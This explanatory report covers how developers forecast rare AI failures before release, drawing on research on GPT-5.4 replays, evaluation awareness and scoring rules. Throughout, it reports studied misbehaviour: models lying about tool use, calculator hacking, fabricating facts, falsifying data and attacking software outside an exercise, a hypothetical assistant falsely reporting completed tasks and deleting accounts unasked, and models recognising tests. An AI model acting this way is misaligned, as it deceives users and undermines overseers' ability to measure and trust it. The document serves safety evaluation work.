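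The forecast for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Forecasts of misuse from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to the risk of all the queries instead of fitting a line to the top ten. This difference matters for a release decision because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

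The forecasts of the riskiest query were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of 50. If 72% of the forecasts were wrong by no more than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The average error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the forecasters started from 1,000 queries instead of 100.

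In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues used the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence as a substitute for the probability of the behaviour. They could calculate this directly from the model's output probabilities, whereas estimating a one-in-a-million chance by repeated sampling takes millions of runs per query. But a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled full answers and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but they chose hazards for which none of 100 sampled queries had produced the term more than half the time, and many of the probabilities were large enough to measure with a few hundred samples.

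The researchers also tested whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports an average error of 0.05 in the forecast probability, against 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller on the questions where a forecast is most needed, those where the model had not yet favoured the bad action in the small sample. For these, the paper reports errors of 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

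The account assistant's forecast extrapolates from 1,000 requests to a million, a factor of 1,000, which is at the limit of what Jones and colleagues tested. They think the method could extrapolate further, but checking that would require a set of queries as large as the deployment.

### Why the line can be too high or too low

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (ICML 2026) finds that the method usually overestimates risk, unless the trial missed a rare kind of failure. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), which appears to be a longer version of the same work, divides the method's error into several parts.

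One part comes from step 3, where the forecaster treats the riskiest of 1,000 requests as a 1-in-1,000 request. Its true rarity depends on luck, and on a logarithmic scale it averages about 1 in 1,780. The tenth riskiest is much closer to its assumed rarity, at about 1 in 105 instead of 1 in 100. Because the plot understates the top request's rarity more, risk seems to grow too quickly as requests get rarer, and the extended line tends to end up too high. A different rule for placing the points can remove this bias, but the random error remains.

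If the true scores in the tail bend away from a straight line, the forecast will also be too high or too low, depending on which way they bend. Ten points from one trial may not show the bend.

The most dangerous errors come from kinds of request that are missing from the trial. Suppose one conversation in 5,000 involves a customer with two accounts under the same name, and the assistant deletes the wrong account in half of these conversations. The chance that a trial of 3,000 conversations contains no such customer is about 55%. A million real conversations would contain about 200 such customers and lead to about 100 wrong deletions. The line would not reflect this risk, because it describes only the kinds of request in the trial.

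Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts can also be too low on real messages. They used conversations labelled toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, whereas Jones and colleagues had found underestimates in only about a third of their cases. Developers therefore cannot count on overprediction as a safety margin. One possible reason for the difference is that Jones and colleagues generated all the queries about a hazard from the same instructions, while real users write many different kinds of message, some of them rare.

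Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tune it (train it further) on many small trials paired with larger simulated deployments, so that the line from the trial predicts the worst cases in the deployment. In a game where users try to extract a secret password from a small language model, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But making a model more predictable can also make it less safe. In one version without a safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore blocks any part of a training update that would reduce the error by raising a risk score. They tested it only on models with up to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

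### Making rare failures easier to observe

Another way to measure a rare failure is to make it more common and then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was 1,000 times as likely as under the original. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the original model's estimated failure rate is 0.1 in 500, or 1 in 5,000.

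Their estimates agreed with those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers, where direct sampling would usually find no failures. The method could therefore supply the elicitation probabilities that Jones and colleagues had to replace with the probability of one sentence.

However, directly sampling 10,000 answers is a weak check on much rarer events. It cannot confirm or refute the lowest published estimates, some of which are as low as 5 in a trillion. The estimation method also needs the model's weights (its internal numbers), so outside experts could not use it on a system they can only send messages to.

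Angell and colleagues then forecast the worst case among new queries, and their forecasts matched the results well. But they split 7,725 reworded questions at random, using 30% for the forecast and 70% for the test. Each question had 25 versions, so almost every question in the test also had versions in the forecasting sample. This made the task easier than forecasting for questions nobody has thought of. The test set was also only a little more than twice the size of the forecasting set.

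*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that approaches a rare event in stages and needs only a model's replies. To find out how often a model writes extremely long replies, for example, a tester could send it random prompts, keep the tenth that got the longest replies, and make small changes to those prompts to find others whose replies are at least as long as the shortest one kept. The tester then keeps the top tenth of the new set and repeats the process. After four rounds, the remaining prompts represent the roughly 1 in 10,000 random prompts that would get the longest replies, although the tester has sent far fewer than 10,000 prompts.

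Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and obtained estimates from as few as 200 replies. Their prompts, however, are strings of word fragments generated from another model's vocabulary, not requests that a customer would write. They state that the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions and do not estimate how often a behaviour will occur in deployment. The method also works only for behaviour that varies by degree, such as length. An unrequested deletion is all-or-nothing, so the telephone company would first have to find a way to measure how close the assistant came to making one.

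Importance sampling and the staged method both produce many of the failures they are meant to measure. Schwarzer and Niekum chose extrapolation partly because deliberately causing severe failures can be dangerous even in a trial. For the account assistant, a sandbox with invented customer records would remove most of that danger.

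## Checking whether the trial resembles deployment

Every estimate so far assumes that the trial resembles deployment. If the simulated customers write more clearly than real ones, or the account system in the sandbox never times out, even a million trials would give the wrong rate. One way to find out how wrong it might be is to predict the rates of several behaviours, release the system, and count how often each occurs in real use. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 with replayed ChatGPT conversations.

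### Forecasting 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4

Of the 20 behaviours chosen, eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment, extremist propaganda or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts came from replaying conversations with GPT-5.4's predecessor, GPT-5.2, and the outcomes came from about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded both, with separate instructions for each behaviour.

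The study compared the forecasts with two baselines. The first is a guess that every behaviour will be as common as it was with GPT-5.2. The second uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts, about 330 times its rate in ordinary use, so the scores need converting before they can serve as forecasts. For each behaviour, the researchers fitted a line relating the logarithms of the test scores and the real rates of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and the prompts cover only nine of the 20 behaviours.

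The table gives Williams and colleagues' figures for how often the simulation beat each baseline at each stage of the analysis. The final corrections fixed the mistyped GPT-5.2 rate and a mistake in the challenging-prompts estimates that had made that baseline look worse than it was. The p-value is the chance of an average advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

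| Version of the analysis | Against GPT-5.2's rates | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| Revised on 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Corrected after the outcomes were known | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The simulation showed no clear overall gain at any stage over the guess that nothing would change. It did better than the challenging prompts at every stage, but the strength of that result varies by version. Williams and colleagues say that the final p-value should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

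### What the simulation got right and wrong

A manager might only want to know whether a behaviour will become more or less common. To predict this, the study compared simulated rates for the old and new models over three successive releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases covered by the challenging prompts. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

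Three of the prompts' six misses on the 13 large changes concern extremism. No model failed any of the extremism prompts, so the prompts predicted no change, which counted as wrong. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the prompts seven times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than a coin toss. Only four of the 13 large changes come from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right. The other nine are reconstructions for models that were already in use.

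Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a line. Some of the behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so a method can get a high correlation just by separating the common ones from the rare ones. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the guess that nothing had changed.

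The typical errors are also similar. OpenAI reports a median multiplicative error of 1.5x across all the simulation's forecasts. On the GPT-5.4 behaviours alone, both the simulation and the no-change guess have a median error of about 1.5x. The simulation was within a factor of two for 15 of the 20 behaviours, compared with 13 for the guess. But the simulation's worst error was 21x, whereas the guess was never wrong by much more than 5x.

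Six of the behaviours show the range of results. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0x |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04x |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7x |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5x |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5x |
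| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21x |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best argument for the method. The real rate tripled, which nobody could have predicted from GPT-5.2's record, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The best argument against the method is its forecast for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web-browsing tool while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall to about a sixth of its previous level, but the real rate more than tripled.

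All five forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low, which is the more dangerous direction of error for a release decision.

The researchers emphasise that the simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. It beat the no-change guess on 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and on only 3 of the 9 others. This comparison is biased in the simulation's favour. The error of the no-change guess is the size of the change, so selecting the behaviours that changed most selects those on which the guess did worst. The selection also can't be made before release, when nobody knows which behaviours will change most.

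A few common behaviours also determine the overall result. The study compares methods with a likelihood score, which penalises forecasts that gave the observed counts a low probability. The simulation's gain from forecasting lies about tools almost exactly cancels its loss from forecasting fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

Calculator hacking was also the behaviour that the researchers' audit would have caught before the release of an earlier model, GPT-5.1. So the simulation could have revealed calculator hacking, even though its later estimate of the behaviour's frequency was badly wrong. As the researchers had predicted, the audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment.

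### Separating differences in the environment from differences in the input

A replay can give the wrong rate because the software around the model differs from the real product, or because people send different messages after release. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running another replay once GPT-5.4 was in use, with messages people had sent to GPT-5.4 itself.

This replay uses the same model and messages as deployment, so if its rate differs from the deployment rate, the difference must come from the environment or from chance. The original forecast and the replay share the same model and environment, so a difference between their rates comes from the messages.

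Suppose the telephone company forecasts 2 false completion reports per 1,000 conversations, and the real rate turns out to be 6. If a replay of the new customers' conversations gives 3, the change in customers accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the environment for a factor of 2. If it gives 8, the change in customers alone would have made the forecast four times too low, but the environment made it a third too high, which hid part of the error.

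For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest misses. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by about 2.5x instead of 21x, which implies that the environment accounts for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking error. They suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the one that serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since fixed.

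This is encouraging, because engineers can repair an environment more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the result applies to successive chat models in the same product, whose users had little reason to change their habits suddenly. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would work as well after a sudden change in what a model can do. If the telephone company's old assistant could not delete records, its log contains few requests to delete them, and repairing the environment will not add those requests.

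A developer can check part of the environment before release by replaying the old model and comparing its simulated rate with its known real rate. For harassment, GPT-5.2's simulated rate was 37.6 per 100,000 and its real rate was 56.0, about 1.5 times higher. Multiplying the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same factor raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. But across the nine forecasts for which the study gives all the necessary rates, this correction would have improved four, made three worse and barely changed the other two.

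A comparison between two models fails when a distortion affects them differently. The GPT-5.5 system card describes a suspected case. OpenAI removes identifying details from conversations before replaying them, and it thinks this may lead the grader to find fabricated facts where there are none, possibly more often for one model than for the other.

### Simulating the tools an agent uses

An agent's environment is much harder to copy, because one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each result may depend on files, websites or databases that have since changed. The telephone company's assistant has the same problem on a smaller scale. If a simulated account system confirms every deletion, the trial cannot show what the assistant would tell a customer when the real system rejects one.

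Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the responses that the tools would have given. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had four aids:

- the original record of the task, so that an identical tool call gets an identical result and past failures, such as a lost connection, happen again
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator can run commands
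- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

In one test of realism, another model was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 was replayed on its own tasks, its rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to those in real use.

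The 49.5% figure shows only that this judge could not tell the two apart, and another judge might notice more. A convincing simulated tool response can also be wrong in a way that matters, such as by reporting that a file exists when the real system had lost it. The original record helps less when the new model takes a different route from the old one, and new behaviour is most likely to appear in those cases.

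Nubank, a digital bank, uses a more modest version for its customer-service agents. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the agent sees the same tool formats in the trial as in real use, but any tool that would read or change live data returns an invented response in the right format. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the trials caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the software to read tool calls. Most of the engineering effort went into integration, and the formats, examples and customer profiles need constant updating to match the live system. Nubank uses the results to choose between versions before testing them on customers, and does not claim to reproduce real use perfectly. The telephone company could use the same method to find out whether version 2 handles a rejected deletion at all, but would learn less about how often deletions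 will be rejected.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish simulated rates, but some are difficult to check. The GPT-5.5 system card warned of "significant biases" in its estimates because replaying GPT-5.4 had not reproduced that model's real rates. OpenAI then changed the simulation before GPT-5.6, which ruled out a fair check of the GPT-5.5 estimates.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by simulating 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor graded the severity of any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without approval. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than the 73 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received. Because these counts are small, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 69%.

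OpenAI presents this as evidence about use inside the company, where tasks differ from the public's. Counting incidents after release would not test the forecast even there, because staff may give Astra harder tasks than they gave Sol. A fair test would replay Sol on the tasks that staff later give Astra. It would also compare Astra's incident rate in replay with its rate in real use, to check whether the simulation resembles deployment.

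OpenAI also changed the monitor between earlier cards and the Astra card, increasing the number of tracked misalignment categories from 6 to 11. The GPT-5.5 card reported a level-3 rate of 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while the Astra card reported 0.135% for Sol. Because the monitor changed, a reader cannot tell how much of the rise comes from the models.

### Replaying public conversations

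Outside experts rarely have access to a developer's private logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated their study with WildChat, a set of conversations people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. The average error was 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for recent private conversations. They also used the results to predict which of two models would behave better, and were right 63.9% of the time.

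Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The public conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 about as often as real use did, although none of the people in them had ever talked to that model.

The method worked much less well for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these than for the rest. That multiple is hard to interpret because they also report an average error of only 3.6x for a group of eight behaviours that includes all six, so they must have calculated the two figures differently. The weakness is unsurprising because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain no more than two user messages, and 3%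 consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for those eight behaviours from 3.6x to 4.0x. For concealed uncertainty, the error roughly tripled, because a reply that sounds certain looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

An outside expert could use public conversations, such as those in WildChat, to identify which failures are common in ordinary chat and which are rare. But for the account assistant, WildChat would be a poor substitute for the company's log, because almost nobody in it is trying to cancel a phone contract.

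### Whether the model can tell that it is in a trial

A trial can copy the messages and the tools well and still mislead if the model recognises it as a trial. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in three ways with GPT-5.2:

- They gave a separate copy of the model the full record of a conversation and asked whether it came from real use or a test.
- They searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment.
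- They searched for "metagaming", which covers any reasoning about how others will grade or oversee the model.

They applied these measures to real conversations, replayed conversations and several traditional sets of tests:

| Source of the conversation | Classed as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
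| Tests for scheming (secretly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

Across the traditional tests, GPT-5.2 classed 98.9% to 100% of the conversations as tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, people were usually trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

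Replays contain fewer of these clues than traditional tests. GPT-5.2 classed real and replayed conversations as tests at similar rates, but this does not prove that it behaves the same in both. It was asked only whether a conversation came from a test, and a replay begins with a real person's message. It might still have noticed differences in the software or tools if asked about them. The calculator-hacking forecast came from the same kind of replay and was wrong by a factor of 21, so a trial can seem real to the model and still give the wrong rate.

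A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a simple linear rule, applied to a model's internal activity, can detect evaluation awareness in all six of the public-weight models it examines. In a family of models for which the study could compare successive stages of training, the later stages made this awareness sharper. The models expressed it only partly in what they wrote, so a search of a model's reasoning gives a minimum for how often it recognises a test.

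The close match between replays and real use may not hold for newer models or for agents. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% of the original runs. Because the original runs came from several models, OpenAI prefers to measure realism with a judge. When the judge compared Astra's simulated runs with the originals, it picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time. But this rate doesn't measure how often Astra itself recognised the simulation, which is the concern. Comparing Astra's simulated runs with its own runs in real use would address that more directly.

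### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, but would otherwise have misbehaved in those runs as often as in the others. The trial will then underestimate its rate of misbehaviour. If the model recognises the test in 10% of runs, the true rate is about 1.1 times the measured one. At 50% it is twice the measured rate, and at 99% it is a hundred times. Under these assumptions, the 9.6% for Astra would hardly affect the estimate, while a traditional test that the model almost always recognises could be nearly worthless for predicting a rate.

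Awareness can also make behaviour worse. A model that believes its surroundings are fake may be careless because it expects no real damage. The UK AI Security Institute found signs of this when it tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises, described in OpenAI's Astra card. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked software outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. In its reasoning, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

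The institute does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognises a simulation, the trial overstates the danger. But models from other companies have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions. A model that attacks only when it believes it is in a simulation could therefore still attack a real system by mistake.

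Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test. But across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41% of runs, and in 51% when it had the most time to reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions are not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

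One way to check whether awareness of being tested affects the results is to remove the runs that show signs of it and recalculate. When OpenAI did this for the simulated coding tasks, Astra received about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol, compared with 53% before. The difference between the models therefore does not seem to depend on the runs in which either mentioned a test. This is still weak evidence about the rate in real use, because unspoken awareness remains in the data and the tasks that prompt such remarks may differ from the rest.

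A stronger experiment would change only the model's awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* shows that researchers can gain some control over this awareness by adjusting a model's internal activity. An expert could then run the same scenarios with awareness raised and lowered, and compare the failure rates. The adjustment might also affect behaviour directly, so the experiment would need a comparison with other adjustments of the same strength. It would also require access to the model's internal activity, which the telephone company would not have if it rents its model from a developer.

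### Looking for the gap before release

The telephone company can do several simpler checks with the records it already has:

1. Run the old assistant through the new trial. In real use, it made false completion reports in 3 of every 1,000 conversations. If the trial gives 1 per 1,000, the trial is probably missing something that causes them.
2. Compare the simulated conversations with last month's log by subject, length, language and type of customer. Then list the requests that version 2 makes possible for the first time, because the log cannot contain them.
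3. Use the same instructions, software and safeguards as in the planned release, and make the simulated account system fail as often as the real one does.
4. Ask people and a separate model to pick out the simulated conversations from a mixture with real ones, and to explain how they could tell. The reasons are more useful than the score, because the testers can then remove the clues.
5. Search the assistant's reasoning, if it is available, for remarks about tests, and compare the failure rates with and without these conversations.
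6. Have staff read a sample of real and simulated conversations without knowing which is which, and check that the grader makes the same mistakes on both.
7. Save everything needed to repeat the trial with the new customers' messages after release, so that the company can separate the effects of the environment and the input.

The first check is the most valuable because it compares the trial with a known real rate. But it needs enough failures to be informative. In 3,000 conversations, the old assistant should produce about nine false completion reports, and chance could easily make that five or fourteen.

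### How much to widen the forecast

The company's interval of 0.08% to 0.41% covers only the chance variation in 3,000 conversations, so the company should not treat it as the full uncertainty, even if none of these checks finds a problem. Widening the forecast of 0.2% by a factor of five in each direction gives a range of 0.04% to 1%, or 400 to 10,000 false completion reports in a million conversations.

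The factor of five comes from the GPT-5.4 study, in which 19 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of five of the real rate. The company's 80% interval of 1 to 4 per 1,000 also looks reasonable by this standard, because it extends a factor of two in each direction and 15 of the 20 forecasts were that close.

Applying these numbers to a telephone assistant is a judgement, because the forecast errors may not be similar. The 20 forecasts all came from one release and shared the same software, so they provide much less evidence than forecasts from 20 separate releases would. They also started from real messages, while the telephone company's customers are simulated. The company also found only six failures, and such a small count adds chance error. If that error is independent of the others, combining it with the factor of five gives a factor of about six.

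An expert who thinks the simulated customers are unrealistic might instead use the factor of 11 from the WildChat study, which gives a range of about 0.02% to 2.2%. One who has seen the trial closely reproduce the old assistant's rate might use a factor of three. Each should record the factor and the reason before release, so that the company can compare the factor with the actual error and choose better next time.

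The counts alone were weak evidence that version 2 is an improvement, and the wider range makes that evidence weaker. Running both assistants through the same trial would help, because some of the errors would affect both. But a fall from 3 to 2 per 1,000 is a change by a factor of 1.5. For changes smaller than that, OpenAI's simulation predicted the direction correctly in only 8 of 14 cases.

For unrequested deletions, the same factor raises the upper limit from 0.1% to 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million conversations. The factor covers differences like those in the GPT-5.4 study, where the simulation could at least produce every behaviour it was meant to measure. It does not cover failures that occur only with a kind of customer missing from the trial, such as one with two accounts under the same name.

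## Measuring calibration once outcomes are known

Suppose the telephone company releases version 2. Of the first million conversations, 2.4 per 1,000 contain a false completion report, and the assistant never deletes a record without a request. The experts had forecast 2 per 1,000 and given an unrequested deletion a 10% chance. An expert who gave the deletion a 40% chance could also claim to have been right. The company needs many forecasts to tell whose probabilities are better calibrated, and a score that experts cannot improve by stating probabilities they don't believe.

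### Proper scoring rules

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters who know how they will be scored may start "hedging" or "playing the system" instead of saying what they think will happen. He proposed a score that gives them no reason to do this. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² over all the forecasts, where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. (Brier's original formula also adds the squared error on the event not happening, which doubles the score for yes-or-no events.) The experts gave a deletion a 10% probability, which scores 0.01 because none happened and would have scored 0.81 if one had.

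Suppose an expert believes the chance is *q* but states *p*. The score that the expert should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only (*p* − *q*)² depends on what the expert states, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. A scoring rule is proper if an honest answer scores at least as well, on average, as any other answer, and strictly proper if every other answer scores worse on average.

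Some scores that look just as sensible are not proper. If the company used the absolute difference between *p* and *y*, where lower is better, an expert who believes 10% would expect a score of 0.18 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying 0%. Experts would learn to say 0% for every disaster they thought unlikely.

The logarithmic score is −log *p* if the event happens and −log(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. Its expected value is −*q* log *p* − (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), whose derivative with respect to *p* is (*p* − *q*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The derivative is negative when *p* is below *q* and positive when *p* is above *q*, so the expected score is again lowest at *p* = *q*.

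The Brier and logarithmic scores treat extreme forecasts very differently. If one expert gives a deletion a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the deletion happens, their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and an expert who said 0% would get an infinite logarithmic penalty.

*Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000, and one expert always says 1 in 10,000 while another always says 3 in 1,000. The Brier score favours the first expert, whose forecast is closer in absolute terms. The logarithmic score favours the second, who is wrong by a factor of three instead of ten. For rare and serious failures, the logarithmic score usually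 better reflects what managers care about. The company should register its choice of score with the forecasts.

### Scoring 50 forecasts

Over two years, the company's experts make 50 probability forecasts about its assistants, such as whether false completion reports will become more common after an update. To keep the example simple, they use only three probabilities:

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Sum of squared errors |
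|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 4 | 20% | 3.4 |
| 50% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% | 4.2 |

The squared errors add up to 10.1, so the Brier score is 10.1/50 = 0.202. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The experts did better than that, but the score alone doesn't show whether poor calibration or poor resolution kept it from being lower.

A formula that Murphy published in 1973 separates the two. It splits the Brier score into reliability, minus resolution, plus uncertainty:

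- Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency: (20 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.15²)/50 = 0.015. Despite the name, a higher number is worse.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, which is 50%: (20 × 0.3² + 10 × 0.1² + 20 × 0.25²)/50 = 0.063.
- Uncertainty is the overall frequency times one minus itself: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It depends only on the events, and is largest when half of them happen.

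Together, 0.015 − 0.063 + 0.25 = 0.202.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the same numbers come from comparing three sets of forecasts. Replacing the experts' probabilities with the frequencies that followed them (20%, 60% and 75%) lowers the Brier score from 0.202 to 0.187, and this improvement of 0.015 is the reliability term. The corrected forecasts score 0.063 better than a constant forecast of 50%, and this difference is the resolution term.

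*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that every proper score can be decomposed in this way. The experts' logarithmic score is 0.618, which is 0.059 (calibration) − 0.133 (resolution) + 0.693 (uncertainty). Poor calibration cancels 44% of what they gained from resolution, compared with 24% on the Brier score, because the logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

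A constant forecast of 50% is a weak baseline, although nobody could have known the overall frequency in advance. Siegert warns that a long-run average is often a poor reference too and can exaggerate what forecasts add. His forecasts of European summer temperatures had a resolution of 0.079 degrees when compared with the long-run average, but only 0.043 when compared with a prediction from the previous summer. The telephone company could similarly compare the experts with a prediction from the previous assistant's record. If that prediction would have scored 0.19 on the same 50 questions, the company would have done better to use it than to ask the experts, who scored 0.202.

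### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line marking perfect calibration. Events that the company's experts gave a 10% chance happened 20% of the time, and events they gave a 50% chance happened 60% of the time, so both points are above the diagonal. Events they gave a 90% chance happened 75% of the time, which puts that point well below the diagonal.

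The observed frequencies rise by only 55 percentage points while the stated probabilities rise by 80, so the line is flatter than the diagonal, which shows overconfidence. The forecasters in Brier's table of 85 rain forecasts were also overconfident. When they gave at least an 80% chance of rain, it rained about half the time.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes points below the diagonal as overconfident and points above it as underconfident. Those labels apply to a language model's confidence that its own answer is correct, where a low number means doubt. A 10% forecast of a deletion instead expresses confidence that there won't be one, so a point above the diagonal at the low end is also a sign of overconfidence. For a release decision, this is the more worrying end, because the events that the experts called unlikely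 happened twice as often as they forecast.

When experts use many different probabilities, there are too few forecasts at each one to give a reliable frequency. Whoever draws the diagram has to group them, and the picture can change with the grouping. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) gives a rule that forms the groups automatically. It starts from the lowest forecasts and merges neighbours whenever a higher stated probability has a lower observed frequency. For example, if 3 of 10 events given a 20% probability happened but only 1 of 10 given 25% did, the rule merges them into one group in which 4 of 20 happened. The company's three groups need no merging because their frequencies already rise with the stated probability.

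### Whether chance could explain the gaps

Even perfectly calibrated experts will rarely have all their points on the diagonal. If 20 independent events each have a true 90% chance, 18 will happen on average, and there is about a 4% chance that 15 or fewer will happen. The other two groups' points are above the diagonal, and the chance of a result at least that high is 13% for one (four or more of 20 events at 10%) and 38% for the other (six or more of ten at 50%).

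In *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, Bröcker and Smith (2006) assume the stated probabilities are right, simulate the outcomes many times, and mark on the diagram the range in which the observed frequency usually falls. For the 20 forecasts at 90%, about 96% of the simulated results fall between 80% and 100%, so the experts' 75% is just outside the range. For the 20 at 10%, about 96% fall between 0% and 20%, and the experts' result is on the edge of that range.

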